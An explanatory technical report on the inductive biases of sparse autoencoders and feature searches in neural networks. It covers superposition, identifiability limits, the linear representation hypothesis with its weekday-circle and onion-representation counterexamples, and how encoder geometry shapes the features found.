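# Inductive biases in the search for features and circuits in neural networks

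## What a search for features is, and why it needs assumptions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Much of the work is a search for features, the properties of an input or of a computation that a network represents, and for circuits, the steps that compute with those features. Many different sets of features fit the numbers inside a network equally well, so every search method has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some answers over others that fit equally well.

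### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. In a language model, a layer computes one list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each of these lists is an activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons computes points in a 512-dimensional space.

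A neuron often responds to several unrelated properties of the input, contrary to the simplest guess, which is that each neuron stands for one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one is active reveals little about what the network is doing.

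The usual response is to look along other directions in the same space. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) took 256 neurons from an early layer of an image classifier and found 256 new directions by clustering the activations. They scored every direction by how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another, and the new directions scored higher than the neurons. They define a feature as a direction whose meaning people can discern. Bricken and colleagues use the word for a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be built, and they leave open whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. The two usages differ when a network represents something that nobody has a word for. A property that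 people can name is better called a concept, and whether a given feature matches a concept is a separate question.

Researchers care about features mainly because of what a network does with them. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) founded the circuits research agenda on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect them, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. A circuit diagram connects features, so a mistake about the features carries over into the circuits.

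One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with small networks trained on synthetic data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more, up to all five in a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A threshold can remove such small readings as long as few features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the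 same condition as an ordering in which far fewer features are active on one input than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and the features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the network has a dimension for each feature. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses this difference. It matters for the search because rotating the axes is enough to separate the features in this network.

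### The sparse coding objective

If features lie along unknown and possibly overlapping directions, a search has to find both the directions and the strength of each feature in every activation. The most widely used method comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They described an image patch as a weighted sum of basic patterns, and used an algorithm to find patterns that could reconstruct the patches with few weights far from zero. On patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature, most of the 192 patterns became localised, oriented edges at several scales, similar to those the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, instead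 produces patterns spread over the whole patch. In a more direct test, on artificial images that each combined a few known components, the algorithm recovered the components even when they were not perpendicular.

Applied to a network, the same two demands become a single quantity to minimise, added up over a large collection of activations:

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

Here x is an activation. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are the candidate feature directions. The code z holds one strength for each atom, so Dz is the weighted sum of atoms that should reconstruct x. The first term measures the reconstruction error. R(z) is a sparsity penalty, ideally the number of non-zero strengths and in practice often the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty). λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The atoms must have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every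 atom and halving every strength would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Classical algorithms alternate between finding the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. That takes a separate optimisation for every activation, which is too slow for billions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with one layer of a network. The encoder computes z = σ(W(x − b)) in a single pass, where W is a learned matrix, b a learned offset and σ a function that sets most entries to zero; the decoder then returns Dz + b. The hidden units, one for each atom, are the latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Three choices of σ are common:

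- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones as they are, so the sparsity has to come from a penalty such as L1.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training adjusts for each latent.

An L1 penalty increases with the strength of active latents, so it shrinks their strengths even when they are rightly active. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists JumpReLU among the designs that researchers introduced to counter this shrinkage. Each encoder also suits some arrangements of features in activation space better than others.

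### Why reconstruction cannot choose the features

Suppose a dictionary D and its codes z rebuild every activation perfectly. Take any invertible matrix Q. Then

Dz = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z),

so the dictionary DQ with the codes Q⁻¹z rebuilds every activation just as perfectly. The atoms are different, and so are the strengths. Reconstruction error is blind to the change, and no quantity of further data will alter that.

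A two-dimensional example with two data points, (3, 0) and (0, 2), shows what a penalty adds. Suppose one dictionary has the ordinary axes as its atoms, and another has the axes rotated by 45°, so its atoms are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries reconstruct the two points exactly.

| | Ordinary axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Code of (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| Code of (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
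| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 7.07 |
| Non-zero strengths | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squares | 13 | 13 |

A penalty on the absolute values of the strengths, or on the number of non-zero strengths, favours the ordinary axes over rotated ones. A penalty on the squared strengths is the same for both, because rotating the axes does not change a vector's length. The search therefore needs an assumption beyond "small codes are better", and sparsity is one that works.

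The penalty returns a single answer, but whether that answer is right depends on the network. If the network's real features were the two diagonal directions, and both were active on both inputs, with opposite signs on one of them, the activations would be the same two points. The penalty would again select the ordinary axes, which would be the wrong features even though the result was sparse and stable.

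Superposition calls for a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, and the codes in such a dictionary can also be ambiguous, even when the atoms are known. If we add the diagonal atom (0.71, 0.71) to the ordinary axes, the point (1, 1) can be written as the sum of both axes at strength 1, as the diagonal alone at strength 1.41, or as any of infinitely many mixtures. The L1 penalty selects the diagonal because its strength of 1.41 is less than the axes' total of 2. But we can't tell from the point alone whether the network stored one feature or two.

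*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) formalizes this worry by proving that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative with the same guaranteed accuracy that activates different atoms on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same atoms but activate different ones on the same input. The paper also shows that the codes are nearly unique if the atoms that occur together in practice are close enough to perpendicular that the length of Dz stays near the length of z. The diagonal atom above violates this condition because it lies at 45° to both of its neighbours.

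Other guarantees of this kind also depend on sparsity. In compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, M dimensions suffice to recover N possible features if at most K are active at once and M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). For a million features with a hundred active, K log(N/K) is about 920, which is well within the width of a modern language model if the constant is modest. However, the bound assumes that the directions are known and that the decoder is the best possible one. Klindt and colleagues point out that an SAE's single-layer encoder falls short of optimal recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has only one active feature. The identifiability result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes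 a cap on the number of features per input, among other conditions. The theorems do not provide a way to check whether real activations meet these conditions.

### The same problem in older fields

Researchers met this obstacle before they began to search for features in language models, in work on disentanglement, which tries to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without labels. For pictures of an object, these factors might be its shape, colour and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible in general. If the data come from two or more statistically independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that every component of f(z) depends on every component of z, while f(z) has the same probability distribution as z.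 A model built on the scrambled factors f(z) can therefore generate the same data as a model built on the real ones. A method given only the data cannot distinguish the two sets of factors, so whatever it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

Such an f is easy to construct. It can rescale each factor to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, rotate the result, and undo the rescaling. The rotation mixes all the factors, but independent Gaussian values with equal spread have the same distribution after any rotation.

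The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that condition. It also assumes that the method has only samples of the data and that the process generating the data from the factors may take any form. It leaves open whether real data have extra structure that a well-chosen bias could exploit. To test how well existing biases work, the team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and tuning parameters mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify good models without labels.

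The result does not transfer directly to sparse dictionaries. An SAE's decoder is linear, which rules out most of the scrambled alternatives, but linearity is itself an assumption. Researchers can also inspect a network's weights and change its activations to see what happens, but the SAE objective does not use the weights or the results of these interventions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) shows how assumptions can make hidden features recoverable. Its task is to recover source signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why this fails in factor analysis, an older statistical method with Gaussian sources. Any rotation of those sources yields the same data distribution, so the data cannot determine the original sources. ICA instead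 assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than its parts are. A direction along which the data look as far from Gaussian as possible is therefore likely to be a single source, and the theory confirms this. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that under strict conditions only the shifts, order, scale and sign of the sources remain undetermined, even with added Gaussian noise.

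Sparse coding gets around this problem in much the same way. Olshausen and Field noted that their penalty is equivalent to a prior belief about how the strengths are distributed. A penalty on absolute values corresponds to a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which is far from Gaussian. A penalty on squares corresponds to a Gaussian, which is why the last row of the table above doesn't distinguish the two dictionaries. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the only real differences between a probabilistic form of dictionary learning and ICA are that dictionary learning has more components than dimensions and allows for noise.

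ICA's assumption suffices only for linear mixtures, a limit that matters for features too. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer identifies the sources, whatever their distributions. For example, given two observed variables, one can replace the second with its rank among all cases that share the same value of the first. The new variable is independent of the first by construction, but it need not be a source. Further assumptions can make the sources identifiable again. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that use how sources change over time, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) relies on sparse connections between sources and observations.

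### Biases, heuristics and whose they are

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) follows Tom Mitchell (1997) in distinguishing restriction biases, which exclude some answers altogether, from preference biases, which only rank the answers that remain. An SAE has both. Its output must be a weighted sum of fixed atoms, a restriction that prevents any single latent from tracing a curve in activation space. The L1 penalty is a preference, since the SAE may still activate many latents on a difficult input if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. TopK replaces this preference with a restriction. With k set to 32, no input can have more than 32 active latents, even if more would improve accuracy. Strong enough evidence can overrule a preference, but a restriction always holds in the output, even if it does not hold in the network.

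A network's training also has biases, which are easy to confuse with those of the tool used to examine it. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features and leaves the other two to share the "off" state, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction favours the ambiguous neuron. The SAE is instead trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which need not favour ambiguity in this way. Its latents are therefore sparse in the first instance because of its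 own objective, and they are informative about the network only if the network's training also led to sparse features. Similarly, some theorists hold that training leads networks towards simple functions, but this would not make the simplest description of a given network the correct one.

Methods also use search heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding where to look and what to discard, with no guarantee of being right. Unlike an assumption, a heuristic is not a claim about the network. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so every practical method takes shortcuts. It may replace the count of active latents with the sum of their absolute values, pick atoms greedily one by one, or compute the whole code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues also restarted latents that had stopped activating and pointed them at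 data the SAE reconstructed badly. If a shortcut makes the search miss features that its assumptions allow, a better algorithm may find them, but if an assumption is false, a better algorithm only reaches the wrong answer more reliably.

A computational shortcut can also be an assumption about the network. Bricken and colleagues chose the weak one-pass encoder partly for speed, but also because they feared that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. On that argument, choosing the weak encoder means assuming that the network reads its own features with something about as simple as one layer.

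### Five assumptions

Five assumptions do most of the work in current searches.

Linearity is the assumption that a feature is a direction in activation space, that its strength is the length along that direction, and that features combine by addition. The product Dz encodes this assumption.

Homogeneity is the assumption that all features are of one kind, so the same format, dimension and sparsity rule fit them all. An SAE, for example, gives every feature one atom and one number. In linear algebra, homogeneity means that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, a property this report covers under linearity.

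Sparsity is the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input. It enters the search through R(z) or the k in TopK.

Simplicity means preferring the explanation with the shortest description among those that are equally faithful to what the network computes. This preference guides how researchers choose dictionary size and prune circuits.

Smoothness is the assumption that small changes in input, meaning or position in a text lead to small changes in the features. The standard SAE objective has no term for this. It is a sum over separate activations, so shuffling them doesn't change the total.

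## Linearity, the assumption that a feature is a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions, an assumption built into an SAE's decoder. Researchers have used the name for several claims of different strength, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others.

### Addition and scaling

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues defined a linear representation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition ran two claims together. It implies that features are one-dimensional, so that a single number describes the state of each. It also implies that features are linear in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

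- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of what each contributes alone.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger instance of a feature has the same direction and a greater length.

Olah considers mathematical linearity the deeper claim. He argues that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that if mathematical linearity failed, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights. The scaling property is homogeneity in the mathematical sense, not the assumption that all features are of one kind.

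The length of a feature's vector can mean different things for different features. Anger comes in degrees, so a longer vector could represent more anger, but a text either mentions Paris or does not. For such all-or-nothing properties, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets length as how strongly the input suggests the property or makes it relevant to predicting the next token.

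Two properties of neural networks give reason to expect linear features. First, a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so a feature of strength x along a direction d contributes x times a constant to that sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that a neuron could not select a non-linear feature in this single step. Second, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that many networks repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, which may favour storing information in directions. But this second argument supports only half of the hypothesis, because rescaling preserves the relative strengths of features but not their absolute strengths.

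*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. A feature is linearly accessible if a linear function of the activation can recover its strength. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the activations are exact sums of feature directions, but a linear function can recover the strengths only approximately because neighbouring features interfere. An SAE relies on both properties, because its decoder adds up directions and its encoder has to recover strengths with little more than a linear function.

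### From some features to all of them

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) separates three claims. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or the vast majority of features this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A network could satisfy the strong hypothesis and still have directions that nobody can interpret.

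The weak hypothesis has considerable support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites studies that found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and changed a model's behaviour by moving its activations along them. But it calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its version of that claim also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that evidence of linearity for one feature does not justify the same claim about another.

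Smith criticizes an argument with two premises, that a network represents everything as directions and that each direction has one understandable meaning. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the network. Some researchers have therefore proposed a safety strategy of listing all the features and checking whether each is safe.

He argues against monosemanticity on the grounds that nobody has defined a simple concept. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds, and a larger dictionary doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large SAE might learn nine atoms, one for each combination, and miss the six underlying features. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in a computer program, which is easy to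 understand within the program but matches nothing in the input or output.

His argument against the strong hypothesis draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program can follow the rule for moving knights without storing that rule, if many smaller mechanisms together produce legal moves. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up every rule would need further rules for using them. A catalogue of features would miss this tacit knowledge. But the argument challenges the catalogue's completeness more than it challenges linearity, since a network could have plenty of tacit knowledge and still store everything explicit as directions.

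One commenter replied that existing techniques can't distinguish a network that doesn't fit the strong hypothesis from one that fits it but has uninterpretable features. Smith agreed that the claims are hard to test separately and suggested looking for a version with sharper predictions. For instance, if a network had one true set of features, a wide enough SAE should converge on it, but he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The same commenter had tested steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, and found that many concepts did not steer well. He took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. It is weak because a badly estimated vector would also fail.

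Another commenter suggested expecting a feature to be a direction when a layer has to make a yes-or-no decision, because the line perpendicular to the decision boundary is a single direction. Information that the network combines without such a decision could occupy a subspace of several dimensions. Smith thought the question was ultimately empirical.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction are parts that are never active together.

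A circle can't be split in either way. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The coordinates are not independent, because a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second. Both coordinates are also non-zero on six of the seven days. Real activations never fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored candidates on how dependent the two coordinates remain under the rotation that makes them most nearly independent, and on how many points lie close to a single line.

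To find candidates, they grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions and reconstructed the activations from each group alone. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century formed circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. They found few other interpretable cases and could not say whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

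They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite having the circles, so a model can have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the team found the plane of the circle at the token for the day or month. They moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. In Mistral, they also tried other points in the plane and found that the angle determined which day the model used.

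These results count against the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis, but not against mathematical linearity. A feature that occupies a plane can be added to other features just as one that occupies a line can, and its distance from the centre can serve as its strength. Each day of the week is then a ray from the centre, and changing the meaning changes the angle. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

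It is harder to say whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional ones. Olah suggested that continuity would favour a single feature, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours in Mistral. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similarly small effects.

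They also asked the model to predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, and the arcs between the days don't seem to represent anything.

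Two other results from Gupta and colleagues fit mathematical linearity well. When they swapped the weekday at the end of excerpts from web pages, the preceding text mainly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as composition by addition predicts. When a prompt divided its confidence equally between two days, the activation stayed near one day's ray but moved 21–27% closer to the centre, which intensity as scaling predicts if strength represents confidence. Seven rays in a plane describe these data better than a continuous ring, although treating the rays as unrelated directions would omit the days' calendar order. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

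The circle does not show how the model adds, either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B computes six months after August, it first adds six and eight to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February. It computes the sum using general-purpose features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than a period of 12. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that models read the starting day or month from the circle but did not show that they add by moving around it.

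The shape of a feature depends on which changes to a representation count as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, stretching activation space along one axis turns a circle into an ellipse but leaves it in a plane. If that change counts as harmless, we can say that the network represents the days of the week in a plane, but not that it represents them on a circle rather than an ellipse.

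### Positions stored as magnitudes

Features can still be added and scaled when weekdays are represented as a circle. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues describe a case in which scaling fails. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without error.

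The team first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state, assigned the rotated dimensions to positions, and replaced the dimensions for chosen positions with those from another sequence. If the guess was right, the network would output the new tokens at exactly those positions. They repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and then tried a different intervention based on magnitude. The share of interventions that produced the intended sequence was as follows:

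| State size | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The idea for the third intervention came from the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, different gates close abruptly at different positions, so each position keeps its own dimensions. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and together, so tokens at different positions share the same directions at different scales. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

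A two-token example shows why this is not linear. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and store the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB then produce the states (1.1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1). These four points lie in that order on a straight line, so the second token alternates between A and B along it, and no linear classifier can read the second token. But it is easy to find in two steps, by identifying the dominant token and then subtracting it to see what remains. A GRU can do the same while it repeats a sequence, because each token it outputs becomes its next input.

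To replace a token in a trained network, the team added the difference between the learned vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled according to position. This worked in the small networks, where the linear interventions failed almost completely. Accuracy in the 64-dimensional network dropped to 21% when they fixed the main scaling parameters. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained here to read the sequence from the state, also failed there, while a probe that removed tokens one at a time was nearly perfect.

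In an onion representation, the state is still a sum of token vectors, so features still compose by addition. But the scale of a token's vector does not represent intensity, because shrinking the vector moves the token to a later position instead of making it weaker. This contradicts the strong linear representation hypothesis, even the version that allows multi-dimensional features.

The counterexample is narrow, though. Onions suit only tasks that retrieve items in order, and networks with 512 or more dimensions had a linear subspace for each position. The magnitude intervention worked on these larger networks too, apparently because it can imitate their gates closing in sequence, so a successful intervention does not by itself prove that a network uses the format the intervention assumes. Csordás and colleagues attribute the small networks' solution to lack of space, since storing 30 tokens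 at nine positions would take 270 separate directions, while an onion needs only 30. They suspect that large language models could face a similar constraint because they also have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test any.

An SAE could reconstruct onion states well and still be misleading. In the two-token example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct all four states perfectly. But the sequence AB has the code (1, 0.1), which someone who assumes that length measures a feature's strength would read as "A, and a faint trace of B".

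## Homogeneity, the assumption that all features are of one kind

An SAE gives every feature the same format: one atom, one non-negative strength and one rule for when the latent is active. The format works well if features are alike in the respects it fixes. But it fixes several at once, and a network can satisfy some of them and violate others:

- Dimension: each latent has one atom, so the SAE has to split a feature that fills a plane across several latents.
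- Number of active latents: TopK activates k latents on every input, whether the input is simple or complicated.
- Encoder shape: every latent is active over a region of activation space with the same general form.
- Firing rate: the sparsity term treats all latents alike, which makes a feature that is present in half of all inputs expensive to represent.
- Meaning: a researcher who labels a latent usually expects the label to hold at every strength and in every text.

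### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analysed how the choice of σ determines which features an SAE can find. Let v be the vector that the encoder computes just before it applies σ. It has one entry for each latent, w·x + c, where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and c is an offset. The usual choices of σ then amount to a projection, which replaces v with the closest point in some set S:

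Π(v) = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S is the set of vectors with no negative entries. If v is (2, −1, 0.5), the closest such vector is (2, 0, 0.5), which is what ReLU returns. For TopK with k = 1, S contains only vectors with at most one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, so the closest is (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a shifted step function, and the step function is also a projection, onto the corners of a cube.

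Training an SAE therefore nests one optimisation inside another. The outer one is ordinary sparse coding, and the inner one restricts the codes to those the encoder can produce. Two SAEs with the same outer objective can learn different features because their encoders allow different codes.

To see which features suit which encoder, Hindupur and colleagues use a term from neuroscience, receptive field, for the set of activations on which a latent is active. A ReLU latent is active when w·x + c is positive, so its receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary, but the receptive field is still a half-space.

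A TopK latent is active only when its entry in v is among the k largest, so the boundaries of its receptive field include points where its entry ties with another latent's. If there are no offsets, multiplying x by a positive number scales every entry of v equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents are active all along a ray from the origin. The receptive field is therefore a union of pyramids that open outwards from the origin, or from a shared centre if the encoder subtracts one first.

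A latent represents only one concept if its receptive field matches the region that the concept occupies, and not otherwise. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a flat boundary has to separate the concept from all others. With TopK, concepts have to differ in angle. They should also have the same dimension, because a concept that varies in more ways needs more latents to reconstruct it, and TopK fixes the number of active latents at k. ReLU and JumpReLU allow dimension to vary more because the number of active latents can differ between inputs.

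Features like the circles and onions in the previous section give some reason to doubt that real concepts meet these conditions, so Hindupur and colleagues tested what happens when concepts have curved boundaries or different numbers of dimensions.

### Clusters, a grammar and photographs

The test of boundaries used six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing one concept. The clusters lay at 60° intervals around the origin, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. The centres of the three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides are 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it and no straight line can separate an inner cluster from the other five.

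Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active). The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1.0 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A half-space that faces an inner cluster squarely scores 0.5 because it also includes the two outer neighbours, which gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. A tilted boundary could exclude one neighbour and reach 0.67, so training did not find even the best half-space.

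TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster, although all six clusters differ in angle. But this was a weak test of angular separation, because the smallest k was 4 and the data had only two dimensions. TopK could reconstruct everything by using two latents as axes for the whole plane, and Hindupur and colleagues report that it did. The SAEs mostly reached similar reconstruction errors, so comparing errors would have revealed little about how their latents differed in meaning.

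The test of dimension used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK activated the same number of latents for each cluster, and its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. The test used only powers of two for k, so the threshold could lie anywhere between about half of a cluster's dimension and slightly more than its full dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

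Trained networks gave similar results. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar that resembles English, and treated parts of speech as the concepts. The parts of speech varied along different numbers of dimensions, so TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU also peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

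The last experiment used DINOv2, an image model, and photographs from ten classes, such as churches and chainsaws. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched some classes much better than others. In all three standard designs, latents that responded most to one class were often active at the same time as latents for another class.

These experiments treat the researchers' labels as the concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belongs to exactly one. SAEs were designed for superposition, but telling clusters apart does not test whether a latent can pick out one feature from a sum of several.

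### An encoder based on distance

If the encoder's shape limits what an SAE can find, a different shape should find different things. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both curved boundaries and unequal dimensions. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures how far the activation lies from each one:

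z = Sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Here wᵢ is the prototype of latent i, and λ is a learned scale. Sparsemax is another projection, onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose three prototypes have squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 from an activation. With λ = 1, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0), so only the latents with the two nearest prototypes are active. With λ = 4, the code is (1, 0, 0), so only the latent with the nearest prototype is active.

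The number of active latents can therefore vary, as it does with ReLU, but each receptive field is a patch around a prototype rather than a half-space. A training penalty on the distance between an activation and its active prototypes pulls the prototypes towards the data.

SpaDE scored an F1 of 1.0 on both the inner and the outer clusters, and at one setting the number of active latents nearly equalled each cluster's dimension. On the artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, even though Hindupur and colleagues fixed its penalty in advance but chose the best of many settings for the other designs. SpaDE also scored highest on every class of photograph, and for a few classes, including tench and French horn, it had a latent that matched the class perfectly.

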